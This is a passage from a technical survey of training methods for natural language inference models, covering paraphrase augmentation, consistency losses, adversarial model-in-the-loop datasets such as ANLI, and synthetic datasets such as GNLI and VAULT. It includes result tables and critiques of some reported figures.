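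Back-translation gives more varied results. It starts with English sentences that already have translations into another language, such as Czech. A program translates the Czech back into English and pairs each result with the original sentence. *Improved Lexically Constrained Decoding for Translation and Monolingual Rewriting* (Hu, Khayrallah and colleagues, 2019) used 141 million such pairs to train a network that rewrites English sentences directly.

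Ordinary back-translation offers little control over what changes. The network that Hu and colleagues trained accepts a list of words that the new sentence must contain or must avoid. For the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors", a developer could ban "animals" and "outdoors", which the SNLI data tie to entailment, so that the NLI model can't rely on them. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) control the grammar instead in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*. They ran a parser over back-translated pairs to record each sentence's grammatical structure, then trained a network to produce the second sentence of a pair from the first sentence and the structure of the second. A user can then give the network a sentence and ask for a paraphrase that follows a given template, such as one that opens with a subordinate clause.

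More recent studies prompt a language model to write paraphrases. The prompt in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) lists four techniques with an example of each: synonyms, different parts of speech, a new sentence structure and different conjunctions. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) reworded instructions for a robot arm. They told the language model to keep every object, spatial relation and any vagueness in the original. If the original has only "the bowl", the paraphrase must not specify which bowl.

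### How a paraphrase gets the wrong label

Suppose the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis "The animals are running" are labeled "entailment". A paraphrasing program changes the hypothesis to "The animals are running away", which sounds much the same. The premise does not say that the dogs are fleeing, so the correct label is now "neutral", but step 3 of the procedure keeps "entailment". A model trained on many such pairs learns to accept details that the premise does not support.

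Small changes like this usually make a sentence slightly more specific or slightly more general. Whether that affects the label depends on which sentence changes:

| Original label | More specific hypothesis | More general hypothesis | More specific premise | More general premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | can change | stays | stays | can change |
| Neutral | can become contradiction | can become entailment | can become either | stays |
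| Contradiction | stays | can change | stays | can change |

For example, the hypothesis "The animals are running" can safely become "The animals are moving", because anything that entails the first sentence also entails the second. As with insertions, these rules assume strict entailment, so they are less certain to hold under the looser standard of SNLI and MultiNLI.

Paraphrasing systems make such errors often enough to matter. Human judges decided that 18.3% of the sentences Iyyer and colleagues' network produced from templates were not paraphrases of the originals. When Hu and colleagues' network rewrote 800 sentences from MultiNLI, crowd workers rated the results 81.7 out of 100 on average for similarity in meaning and accepted 90.9% as fluent. Even an example in Raj and colleagues' prompt changes the meaning, turning "Did you want to go to the store, but were you too busy?" into "Although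 you were busy, did you still want to go to the store?" The rewrite takes for granted that the person was busy, which was part of the original question.

The filter in step 2 has to catch these errors. One simple measure is the Jaccard index, which compares the sets of words *A* and *B* in the two sentences:

*J* = (words in both *A* and *B*) / (words in *A* or *B*).

To train their network, Hu and colleagues selected sentence pairs with a word-overlap index between 0.25 and 0.65. The upper limit removes near copies and the lower one removes unrelated sentences. But word overlap is a poor measure of meaning. "The dogs are running" and "The dogs are sleeping" share three of five words, so their index of 0.6 is within the limits. "There are animals outdoors" and "Some creatures are out in the open air" share one word of eleven, for an index of 0.09, although the second is a good paraphrase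 of the first. Hu and colleagues therefore also required a minimum score from a model that rates paraphrases.

A stricter filter uses a second language model to check whether the two sentences are equivalent. Li and colleagues combined such a judge with a threshold on the similarity of the sentences' vectors. Of about 2,000 candidate robot instructions, the judge rejected 115 and the similarity threshold only 3. One rejected instruction changed placing an object carefully to dropping it, yet its similarity to the original was 0.93 on a scale where identical sentences score 1.

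The judge may still have passed many instructions that changed the task. One of the researchers read 240 of the instructions that had passed and decided that 78 of them (32%) did so. This is one person's opinion and may be too strict, and excluding the doubtful instructions hardly changed the results for the robots. The rate is still much higher than the 4% that Verma and colleagues found when they checked PaRTE.

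### Copying the label or comparing the outputs

Plain data augmentation treats a paraphrased pair as one more labeled example. A consistency loss compares the model's outputs for the original and the paraphrase and penalizes any difference. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) use a common form of this loss in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. Their model answers yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, but the formula works equally well with NLI's three labels.

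Let *p*(*l*) be the probability that the model gives to label *l* for the original pair, and *q*(*l*) the probability for the paraphrased pair. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from the other:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*l*) ln [*p*(*l*) / *q*(*l*)].

The result depends on which of the two comes first, so the symmetric version averages both directions:

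*L*consistency = ½ [KL(*p* ‖ *q*) + KL(*q* ‖ *p*)].

If *y* is the correct label, the full loss adds a term for accuracy with a weight λ:

*L* = *L*consistency + λ [−ln *p*(*y*) − ln *q*(*y*)].

Suppose the premise entails both versions of a hypothesis, and a model gives these probabilities:

| Version | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Paraphrase | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

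The model's answer flips from "entailment" to "neutral". The consistency loss is 0.37 and the accuracy term is 1.14, for a total of 1.51 if λ is 1. Training changes the model to lower this total.

The consistency loss alone is not enough, because a model can reduce it to zero without using the text. For example, a model might give "entailment" a probability of 98% and each of the other labels 1% for every pair. Its outputs for the original and the paraphrase are then identical, so its consistency loss is zero. The accuracy term penalizes this model's errors, since it is 0.04 for an entailed pair but 9.21 for a neutral or contradicted one.

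Sadanandan and Behzadan saw this happen when they trained MedGemma-4B, a model for medical text and images, with the consistency loss alone. It began to answer "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance. They then added the accuracy term with λ = 1 and trained on 500 pairs of questions. On 158 test questions, the number of answers that flipped fell from 23 (14.6%) to 7 (4.4%), and accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions. In early experiments, a larger λ reduced the gain in consistency, and a smaller one risked the model partly reverting to the constant answer.

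The model's confidence also varied less between paraphrases. Before the training, it had in one case favored "Yes" over "No" by odds of more than 6,000 to 1 for "Is there pleural effusion?", but leaned towards "No" for "Is pleural fluid present?" A flip rate does not measure the size of such shifts, and it misses those that almost change the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore measured the average difference in log-odds between the two versions of a question, which fell from 1.63 to 0.33.

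However, their experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the consistency loss, because they did not report results for training with the accuracy term alone. That term covers both the original and the paraphrase, so using it alone would be plain augmentation.

Li and colleagues did make this comparison, in robotics. OpenVLA is a model with 7 billion parameters that moves a robot arm according to camera images and a written instruction. The version they studied had learned ten simulated tasks, each from a single fixed instruction. They continued its training on the same demonstrations with different mixtures of original and reworded instructions. The table gives the share of attempts, in per cent, in which the robot completed its task:

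| Further training | Original instructions | Reworded instructions | Rewordings held out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| Original instructions only | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 |
| Rewordings only | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| Half originals, half rewordings | 82.4 | 78.4 | not tested |
| Both versions, with consistency loss | 84.4 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| Both versions, with a tenth of that loss | 81.2 | 82.4 | not tested |

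Plain augmentation removed almost all of the effect of rewording. Further training on the original instructions did not, so the improvement came from the new wordings rather than the extra training. The consistency loss made no measurable difference. Each figure comes from 250 attempts, and two runs of the unchanged model differed by 2 points, so the small gaps between the last four rows could be due to chance.

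The consistency loss may have added so little because *p* and *q* are already nearly equal when a model gives the correct label nearly all the probability for both versions, which leaves little for the loss to reduce. The loss doesn't use labels, so it could help more where they are scarce, but something else must then keep the model from giving the same answer to every input. Either method may also have a smaller effect on an NLI model, which trains on hundreds of thousands of sentences, than on this robot model, which trained on ten.

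Neither method handles faulty paraphrases correctly. If "The animals are running away" enters the training data as a paraphrase of "The animals are running", augmentation trains the model to predict the wrong label. The consistency loss penalizes the model for making different predictions for the two sentences and, because the loss is symmetric, also pushes the correct prediction for the original sentence towards "neutral".

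### Results on NLI

Iyyer and colleagues tested their method on SICK, an NLI dataset of short descriptive sentences with the usual three labels. They rewrote its sentences with their templates and looked for paraphrases that changed a correct prediction to a wrong one, similar to what Arakelyan and colleagues measured with their fooling rate. Adding paraphrases to the training data made the model more robust to changes in sentence structure without reducing its accuracy on the original examples. The same network generated the paraphrases for training and testing, which makes the test easier than one with human paraphrases.

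Hu and colleagues also report better results on NLI, question answering and translation after adding paraphrased sentences to the training data. They paraphrased the sentences without considering the labels. This is evidence that paraphrases can help with ordinary NLI, which is a different aim from keeping a model's answers the same when the wording changes.

The most detailed figures concern one specific change, from the active to the passive voice. In *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, a program rewrote hypotheses such as "A woman is using a large umbrella" as "A large umbrella is being used by a woman". The researchers added about 130,000 of these passive versions to the 549,000 training pairs of SNLI. They also added about 39,000 versions with the roles swapped, such as "A woman is being used by a large umbrella", which they labeled as contradictions. Accuracy in per cent,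 before and after this training, was:

| Model | Original | Passive | Passive with swapped roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention, before | 84.6 | 83.0 | 1.1 |
| Decomposable attention, after | 85.2 | 73.3 | 50.4 |
| ESIM, before | 87.9 | 80.8 | 1.4 |
| ESIM, after | 87.8 | 86.7 | 98.3 |
| Early pretrained transformer, before | 89.8 | 84.3 | 5.4 |
| Early pretrained transformer, after | 89.5 | 89.2 | 99.2 |

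For ESIM and the transformer, training on paraphrased examples nearly closed the accuracy gap between active and passive sentences and hardly changed accuracy on the original examples. But a fixed grammatical change is a favorable case, because the program makes it the same way every time and it rarely changes the meaning.

Freer paraphrases have sometimes made things worse. *VAULT*, whose main subject is a way of generating difficult examples, includes paraphrase augmentation as a comparison. The model is RoBERTa-base, already trained on SNLI. Accuracy in per cent was:

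| Test set | No extra data | With paraphrases | With other machine-written examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 88.5 | 84.7 | 89.4 |
| ANLI | 75.0 | 72.4 | 77.1 |
| MultiNLI | 54.7 | 50.0 | 57.6 |

The last column is for a large set of new NLI examples written by a language model. These raised accuracy slightly, so machine-written training data were not harmful in general. The paraphrases lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points on all three test sets. The paper does not explain how the paraphrases were made or whether anyone checked their labels, so we can't tell whether wrong labels caused the drop.

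The scores without extra data are also strange. RoBERTa-base does far better on ANLI than on MultiNLI in *VAULT*, but ANLI was much harder for the models that Arakelyan and colleagues tested. This is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact size of the drop. *VAULT* also reports accuracy, not consistency, so the model may have become more consistent on paraphrases while making more errors overall. A flip rate on checked pairs, such as those in PaRTE, would show whether it had.

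In the inoculation experiment by Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, training on paraphrases barely changed accuracy on them. There may be little accuracy to gain, since rewording hardly lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on PaRTE. The main benefit of paraphrase training may be more consistent answers across rewordings, which studies that report only accuracy would miss.

### Edits that should change the answer

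A model can also become too stable. If rewording never changes the label in its training data, the model can learn to give the same answer to all sentences with similar words, even when their meanings differ.

Before the extra training, for example, the three models labeled at most 5.4% of the sentences with swapped roles correctly. They treated "A woman is being used by a large umbrella" as if it meant the same as the original, and they would have reached high consistency on a test made only of passives. Training on correct passives alone would not have penalized this error, so the researchers added the swapped versions, which contain the same words as the passives but have the opposite label.

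ESIM and the transformer then got more than 98% of the swapped sentences right. The decomposable attention model ignores word order, so it could not give different answers to a passive sentence and its swapped version. It got about half of the swapped sentences right, and its accuracy on correct passives fell by almost 10 points. Adding such examples can therefore reduce accuracy if the model cannot distinguish them from correct passives.

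Even the two better models may get much of their scores from a shortcut. Most swapped sentences are absurd, so a model can reject one like "A man is being worn by a hat" without using the premise. A hypothesis-only model trained on the same enlarged dataset got 96.0% of the swapped sentences right.

To remove this cue, the researchers turned to FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with many names of people, and swapped the names. "Lois Lane's name was taken from Lola Lane's name" is no more absurd than the reverse. The hypothesis-only model got 15.9% of these examples right. After training on them, ESIM's accuracy rose from 2.9% to 62.3% and the transformer's from 0% to 75.4%. The models had learned something about who did what to whom, but less than the umbrella sentences suggested. The test had only 69 examples. The training data contained only 3,154 swapped-name examples among more than 600,000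 ordinary ones, so a larger share might have taught the models more.

Li and colleagues ran a similar check on their robot, because a robot that ignores its instructions would also be robust to rewording. They gave it the instruction for a different task in the same scene and recorded how often it completed the original task anyway. This happened in 2.4% of attempts before the training on reworded instructions and 2.8% afterwards, so the robot had become robust to rewording while still following its instructions. The rate was 4.8% for the version trained with the consistency loss, only five attempts more than with plain augmentation.

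A developer of an NLI model can measure two rates on edited sentences: how often the model's answer changes when it should stay the same, and how often it fails to change when it should. Training succeeds only if the first rate falls and the second doesn't rise.

### Language models trained on paraphrased questions

Studies from 2025 and 2026 apply paraphrase training to language models that answer questions, which is a different task from NLI. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, collected multiple-choice questions and had two commercial language models reword each one. For each of the three wordings, the model under test answers the question eight times with the options in a different order. Its accuracy for each wording is the share of the eight answers that are right, and the standard deviation of the three accuracies shows how much the wording matters. The final score is

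−log₂ (average standard deviation),

so a higher score means more consistent accuracy, and a gain of 1 means that the spread has halved.

Choi then fine-tuned three small models to check their own consistency. The training examples tell the model to restate the question, write a paraphrase, and confirm that it would choose the same option for both. Converted from Choi's scores back to the average spread in percentage points, the results were:

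| Model and type of question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1 | 79.8 | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8 | 68.5 | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7 | 73.5 | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4 | 40.5 | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2 | 82.1 | 13.9 | 13.2 |
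| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 94.2 | 95.1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Consistency improved in five of the six cases. The largest improvements were for Llama, but they are probably overstated. Choi kept only questions on which this same Llama model had got all eight answers right for one or two of the three wordings but not for all three. The original Llama is therefore inconsistent on every test question, and almost any change to the model would make it look more consistent. Choi did not use the other two models to choose the questions, and their spread on general knowledge fell by only 0.7 to 2 points.

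In mathematics, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, and the opposite happened to Mistral. Mistral's original accuracy was low, and a model that gets every wording of a question wrong has a spread of zero. Its spread can rise as it learns to solve some of the wordings. Similarly, the RoBERTa models of Srikanth and colleagues became less consistent when they learned to tell examples apart.

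Raj and colleagues use a stronger model to write the training data, in a procedure they call Chain of Guidance:

1. The model paraphrases a question.
2. It answers each paraphrase separately.
3. It shortens each answer to one or two words.
4. For each paraphrase, it sees all the short answers together with the known correct answer to the original question, and picks the best one.

In step 4, the model chooses an answer instead of copying the label. If a paraphrase changes the question's meaning, the model can in principle choose an answer that fits the new question. But it can also choose wrongly, whereas a copied answer is always correct if the paraphrase is faithful.

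Raj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on the resulting questions and answers. The fine-tuned models were more than twice as consistent as the originals, and were also consistent on datasets not used in training. They measured consistency as the average similarity between a model's answers to different wordings of a question, so it does not depend on whether the answers are correct.

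AmbigQA, one of the datasets in the study, contains pairs of questions that look almost alike but have different answers. For example, the Simpsons first appeared on television in April 1987 as a short cartoon within another show, and in December 1989 as a half-hour program of their own. A model that treated questions about these two debuts as paraphrases would get one of them wrong. Like the swapped names in NLI, such pairs require a model to recognize when a small change in wording changes the meaning.

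Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, train the paraphrasing model itself. They began with the observation that paraphrases tend to be either too close to the original to be useful or too free to be safe. In their comparison, a language model judged whether paraphrases of the same set of questions were equivalent to the originals, and a separate score measured how varied they were:

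| Paraphrasing model | Judged equivalent | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98.7% | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.4% | 0.88 |
| Hallucination-R1 | 87.5% | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.7% | 0.90 |

DeepSeek-V3 was also the judge and may have favored its own paraphrases. Hallucination-R1 is a version of Qwen2.5-3B that Yu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage rewards paraphrases that are equivalent to the original and varied. The second rewards a paraphrase only if it also causes a question-answering model to get a question wrong that it had answered correctly. Neither stage rewards a paraphrase that fails the judge's test of equivalence.

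The paraphrases exposed errors even in models that were not used in the training. GPT-5 was tested on paraphrases of simple factual questions it had answered correctly. It gave a wrong answer to a single paraphrase in 9.9% of cases, and to at least one of five paraphrases in 26.0%. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 40.1% and 86.7%. In a small fine-tuning experiment, training on these paraphrases improved accuracy on reworded questions.

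However, rewarding a paraphraser for causing errors makes faulty paraphrases more of a problem. If the judge accepts a paraphrase that changes the meaning, the new answer is likely to differ from the original one, which counts as a success for the paraphraser. Suppose a judge accepts 1,000 paraphrases, 50 of which change the meaning. If 40 of those 50 produce a mismatch, and so do 95 of the 950 faithful ones, then 40 of the 135 apparent errors, or about 30%, come from faulty paraphrases. A developer who trains only on the apparent errors would therefore get about six times the 5% rate of wrong labels in the full set. Having people check just those 135 paraphrases would remove most of the faulty ones with far less work than checking all 1,000.

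## Training on examples chosen because the model fails on them

Yu and colleagues rewarded their paraphraser for sentences that made another model err. Other researchers apply the same idea to NLI examples of any kind. They collect new examples and select those that a current model gets wrong, which are called model-in-the-loop data.

### How the loop works

1. A person or a language model writes a hypothesis for a given premise and an intended label.
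2. The current NLI model labels the pair. If its answer differs from the intended label, the pair is a possible failure.
3. Other people or models check whether the intended label is right.
4. Developers add the confirmed failures to the training data and retrain the model.
5. They repeat the process with the retrained model.

A developer who trains on sentences containing "and true is true", on passive sentences, or on examples from an automatic word-substitution attack has chosen in advance which weakness to repair. In human-in-the-loop data collection, nobody has to identify the weakness beforehand, because writers try whatever might fool the model. A trick stops working once the model has learned to handle it.

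The loop has the same drawback as Yu and colleagues' method, which is that selecting failures also selects labeling mistakes. Suppose that writers give a share *e* of pairs the wrong label, and that the model errs on a share *f* of all pairs. With two labels, the model appears to fail on a mislabeled pair whenever its answer is in fact correct. The share of apparent failures that are really labeling mistakes is therefore

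*e*(1 − *f*) / [*e*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *e*)*f*].

If *e* is 5% and *f* is 20%, this share is 17%. If the model improves until *f* is also 5%, the share rises to 50%, so the label check in step 3 matters more with every round.

### Adversarial NLI

The best-known dataset of this kind is ANLI, collected in three rounds for *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019). Crowd workers saw a short passage and a target label, and wrote hypotheses until the model gave a label other than the target or they ran out of tries. They saw the model's label probabilities after each try and earned a bonus for each failure that other workers confirmed.

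In one example, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral".

The first round targeted BERT trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The second targeted a group of RoBERTa models trained on those two datasets, the first round's data and the fact-checking dataset FEVER. The third targeted RoBERTa models trained on all of these and the second round's data. The third round also added news, fiction and other kinds of text to the Wikipedia passages.

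| Round | Training examples | Apparent failures | Confirmed failures | Share confirmed | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,946 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 45,460 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 49% | 6.4 |
| 3 | 100,459 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 49% | 6.4 |

The models became harder to fool, and the checkers confirmed a smaller share of the apparent failures, as the formula predicts. Failures rose slightly in round 3 because of the new kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages alone, the confirmed failure rate fell further, to 6.9%.

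The test sets contain only confirmed failures, but most of the training set consists of examples the model got right, since it failed on less than a fifth of the examples overall. Nie and colleagues found that confirmed failures were much more useful training data than an equal amount of unverified examples. In the later rounds, training on the unverified examples gave results no better than guessing.

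### What training on ANLI improved

BERT's scores show most clearly how far each round helped with the next, because rounds 2 and 3 did not target BERT. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| With round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 86.3 |
| With rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 86.3 |
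| With all three rounds | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 85.6 |

The model scores zero on the first test set because that set consists of examples it got wrong. Each round's training data mainly improved accuracy on that round's test set. Adding the second round's data, for example, raised accuracy by 12.6 points on the second test set but only 4.1 points on the third.

RoBERTa's overall accuracy on ANLI rose from 31.1% to 53.7% when it was trained on all three rounds and FEVER, with no loss on SNLI or MultiNLI. However, much of this gain could come from shortcuts. A RoBERTa trained on the same data but shown only the hypotheses scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, while the model that also saw the premises scored 48.9% and 44.4%. Nie and colleagues conclude that these tests are so hard that the best models of the time could barely beat a model that saw only the hypothesis. The small gap also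 makes the gains on these two rounds weak evidence of better inference.

Selecting failures may even create such shortcuts. If a model wrongly treats "no" as a sign of contradiction, writers will fool it with hypotheses that contain "no" and are not contradictions. In the new data, "no" then becomes a cue against contradiction.

The stress tests are a better check, because nobody wrote them to fool RoBERTa. Its accuracy on them in per cent, for the matched genres where there is a choice, was:

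| Stress test | Without ANLI | With ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1 | 80.6 |
| Antonyms | 81.6 | 85.9 |
| Length mismatch | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| Spelling errors | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Negation | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| Word overlap | 67.9 | 67.4 |

RoBERTa's results don't support Nie and colleagues' suggestion that ANLI is particularly useful for tests including negation and word overlap. After training on more than 160,000 new examples, RoBERTa was just as vulnerable to "and true is true" as before, whereas 100 examples of that phrase had nearly closed ESIM's gap. This is probably because people trying to fool a model with a sensible hypothesis don't write "and true is true". They do use numbers, dates and ages, which played a part in 38% of the development examples the researchers analyzed from the first round and 32% of those from the second. This fits the large gain on numerical reasoning.

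### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Three rounds may be too few to show what the loop can do. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20, and made this affordable by using only ten paragraphs as premises. They collected 11,000 hypotheses in each of three ways:

- Workers wrote hypotheses without seeing a model's answers.
- Workers tried to fool a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout.
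- Workers tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round.

After other workers checked the examples, about 7,000 remained in each set. The task had two labels, entailed or not entailed. For the test, the researchers and five other specialists wrote about 1,000 hypotheses for the same paragraphs without trying to fool a model. This avoids a weakness of ANLI's test sets, which give an advantage to models that differ from the one the writers tried to fool.

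For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best accuracy. Accuracy with ordinary data then leveled off, while accuracy with data collected against the retrained model kept rising. After 20 rounds, a model trained on that data made 26% fewer errors than one trained on ordinary data. The best model scored 84.4%, which implies about 79% for ordinary data. People scored 93.2%.

Some of the advantage was specific to the model that the workers had attacked. ALBERT, a different encoder, scored 83.1% when trained on the ordinary data, 84.6% when trained on the data collected against the unchanging model, and 85.8% when trained on the data collected against the retrained model. Compared with ordinary data, the data collected against the retrained model reduced ALBERT's errors by 16%, while it reduced the attacked model's errors by 26%.

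The examples written against the retrained model were more varied and had fewer clues to the label in the hypothesis. A hypothesis-only model scored 69.7% on them, compared with 75.4% on the ordinary ones. They also cost about twice as much each, so a developer with a small budget may do better with ordinary examples. Wallace and colleagues argue that the adversarial examples are still better value in a large collection, because ordinary data stops helping. But the benefit was limited to the ten paragraphs. Accuracy on MultiNLI and on the word-overlap test from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* stayed about the same with all three kinds of data.

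### Machine-written examples without a target

Language models can write examples far more cheaply than crowd workers, whether or not the examples are meant to make a particular model fail. *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models* (Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) introduces GNLI, a dataset of about 685,000 examples generated without a target model. One language model wrote premises in 38 kinds of text, from recipes to legal documents. A second, trained on MultiNLI, added a hypothesis and a label to each premise.

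Three of the researchers labeled 500 examples by hand. On the 490 where at least two agreed, GNLI's label matched theirs 80.4% of the time. An error rate near 20% is tolerable only because nobody chose the examples because a model failed on them. If a model erred on 10% of such examples, the formula above implies that 69% of its apparent failures would be labeling mistakes.

The table compares T5 models trained on different datasets, in three sizes given in millions of parameters. TRUE is a collection of 11 tests of whether a text is factually consistent with its source. Its score is the percentage chance that a model ranks a random consistent text above a random inconsistent one, so guessing gives 50.

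| Training data | TRUE, 60M | TRUE, 770M | TRUE, 11,000M | ANLI accuracy, 60M | ANLI accuracy, 770M | ANLI accuracy, 11,000M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 63.5 | 77.8 | 82.8 | 31.3 | 40.2 | 55.4 |
| ANLI | 51.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 | 48.3 | 63.6 | 73.4 |
| GNLI | 72.1 | 84.7 | 85.8 | 33.0 | 45.7 | 57.9 |

Training on GNLI gave the best results of the three for checking facts, especially with the smallest model, but it barely improved accuracy on ANLI. Training on ANLI left the smallest model close to chance on TRUE, although it helped the medium-sized one. A small model may not be able to learn much from examples this hard. ANLI also has less than half as many examples as MultiNLI, which may be part of the reason.

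### VAULT

*VAULT* combines the two approaches, with language models writing the examples and a target model selecting them. The target is RoBERTa-base, already trained on SNLI. The loop runs as follows:

1. **Retrieval.** For each SNLI premise, a program finds similar training examples with each of the three labels. After putting both measures on the same scale, it ranks candidates by 0.83 × similarity in meaning + 0.17 × similarity in wording.
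2. **Generation.** Llama 4 Scout, a language model, sees these examples and writes a new hypothesis for a requested label.
3. **Failure filter.** The program discards the hypothesis if RoBERTa gives the requested label.
4. **Judges.** Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B each label the pair. It stays only if all three choose the requested label.
5. **Retraining.** RoBERTa trains on a mixture of the new examples and original SNLI examples, and the loop starts again.

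One of the published outputs shows why step 4 is necessary. Llama was asked for a neutral hypothesis about a woman looking towards a valley and wrote "The woman is looking at something." The premise entails this, so RoBERTa would probably predict entailment, which is correct but would look like a failure because the intended label is neutral.

But the judges limit which examples the loop can find. They discard any example that one of them gets wrong, so those that remain are difficult for RoBERTa-base but easy for three larger models. The judges also make many mistakes on harder examples. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and a close relative of the third judge on round 3 of ANLI. Without worked examples in the prompt, the three models scored between 60.0 and 61.5 on macro-F1, a measure that gives each label equal weight.

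About 30,000 candidates for each method of retrieval yielded 6,637 examples with retrieval by meaning and 5,991 with retrieval by wording. *VAULT* reports these gains in accuracy for RoBERTa-base:

| Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 88.48% | 92.60% |
| ANLI | 75.04% | 80.95% |
| MultiNLI | 54.67% | 71.99% |

### Are the gains believable?

The SNLI scores are normal for RoBERTa, but a starting score of 75% on ANLI is very unlikely for a model with 125 million parameters trained only on photo captions. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, a RoBERTa model trained on both SNLI and MultiNLI scored 31.1% on ANLI. The 11-billion-parameter T5 model scored 73.4% after training on ANLI itself, and Madaan and colleagues found ANLI challenging even for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

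A single run on ANLI's full test set also cannot give exactly 75.04% or 80.95%. The three test sets have 3,200 examples in total, so getting 2,401 right gives 75.03% and getting 2,402 right gives 75.06%. The same arithmetic rules out 80.95%. The scores could be averages over several runs or rounds, or they could come from a different selection of examples, possibly ANLI's training set, which is much easier because the target models got most of its examples right.

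The starting score on MultiNLI, 54.67% for RoBERTa-base, looks too low. A follow-up paper by the same team reports 68.1% for RoBERTa-large and 61.9% for a small language model without the extra training. The 17-point gain on MultiNLI, the largest of the three, may therefore be partly due to a faulty baseline.

The comparison with GNLI is doubtful for a related reason. *VAULT* reports that GNLI raised RoBERTa-base only to 57.6% on MultiNLI, and concludes that a small set of targeted examples works better than a huge untargeted one. But Hosseini and colleagues did not release GNLI, so it is unclear which data the comparison used. In their own experiments, the smallest T5 model scored 82.2% on MultiNLI after training on GNLI, which is 10 points above the best result in *VAULT*, with a model half the size. However, GNLI has an advantage on this test because the language model that wrote its hypotheses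 had learned from MultiNLI.

The judges may also have filtered the test items, not just the training examples. That would make the test easier, because items on which three models agree tend to have clear answers. An appendix describes an experiment that kept the SNLI test examples on which the judges agreed and measured accuracy "on the remaining items". The accuracy with three judges, 92.13%, also appears in the main results.

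The judges probably filtered the training data, which would be less worrying than filtering the test set. One judge accepted 16,147 examples, but the SNLI test set has only about 10,000 pairs. All three judges accepted 6,438, which is close to the number of new training examples. But the appendix describes the filtering badly and doesn't rule out that the test set was filtered too.

### Which way the mixture runs

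The best results came from a mixing ratio of 1:4, but the paper is inconsistent about which way the ratio runs. Its formula, which the earlier section on inoculation followed, has one original example for every four new ones, while its discussion of the results has one new example for every four originals. A developer who picks the wrong version would use 16 times too much or too little original data per new example.

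The accuracy scores, in per cent, help to decide between the two:

| Ratio | Original data, by the formula | Original data, by the discussion | SNLI | ANLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 90.54 | 79.12 | 69.21 |
| 1:1 | 50% | 50% | 90.78 | 80.43 | 69.37 |
| 1:2 | 33% | 67% | 92.33 | 80.67 | 70.59 |
| 1:3 | 25% | 75% | 92.41 | 80.89 | 69.81 |
| 1:4 | 20% | 80% | 92.60 | 80.95 | 71.99 |

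The ratio more likely means one new example for every four originals. This reading matches the discussion, and under it accuracy on SNLI and ANLI rises steadily with the share of original data. The formula would instead mean that some original data helps but less of it is better, which is a strange pattern. An appendix also gives the ratio of generated to original examples as 1:4.

The mixture was meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting, but the table shows no sign of it. Even with no original data, accuracy on SNLI was 2 points higher than before the extra training. The mixture may have helped for another reason, such as balancing the unusual style of the new examples, whose hypotheses average 16 to 17 words, about twice as many as SNLI's.

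### Learning which failures to train on

Some failures are more useful for training than others, since many may be near-copies of each other and some may be too unusual to matter. *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) extends *VAULT* with a program that learns which kinds of failure to train on. After the judges approve the failures, the program groups similar ones into clusters. One cluster might contain errors about negation and another errors about numbers.

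A small neural network then decides which clusters to include in the next round of training. It sees a description of each cluster, including its size, the target model's average loss and uncertainty on it, and how much it differs from clusters chosen before. This setup is a contextual bandit, a learner that chooses among described options and finds out only how well its own choices worked. After the target model has retrained, the network receives the reward

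*G* = robustness gain − β₁ × forgetting − β₂ × cost.

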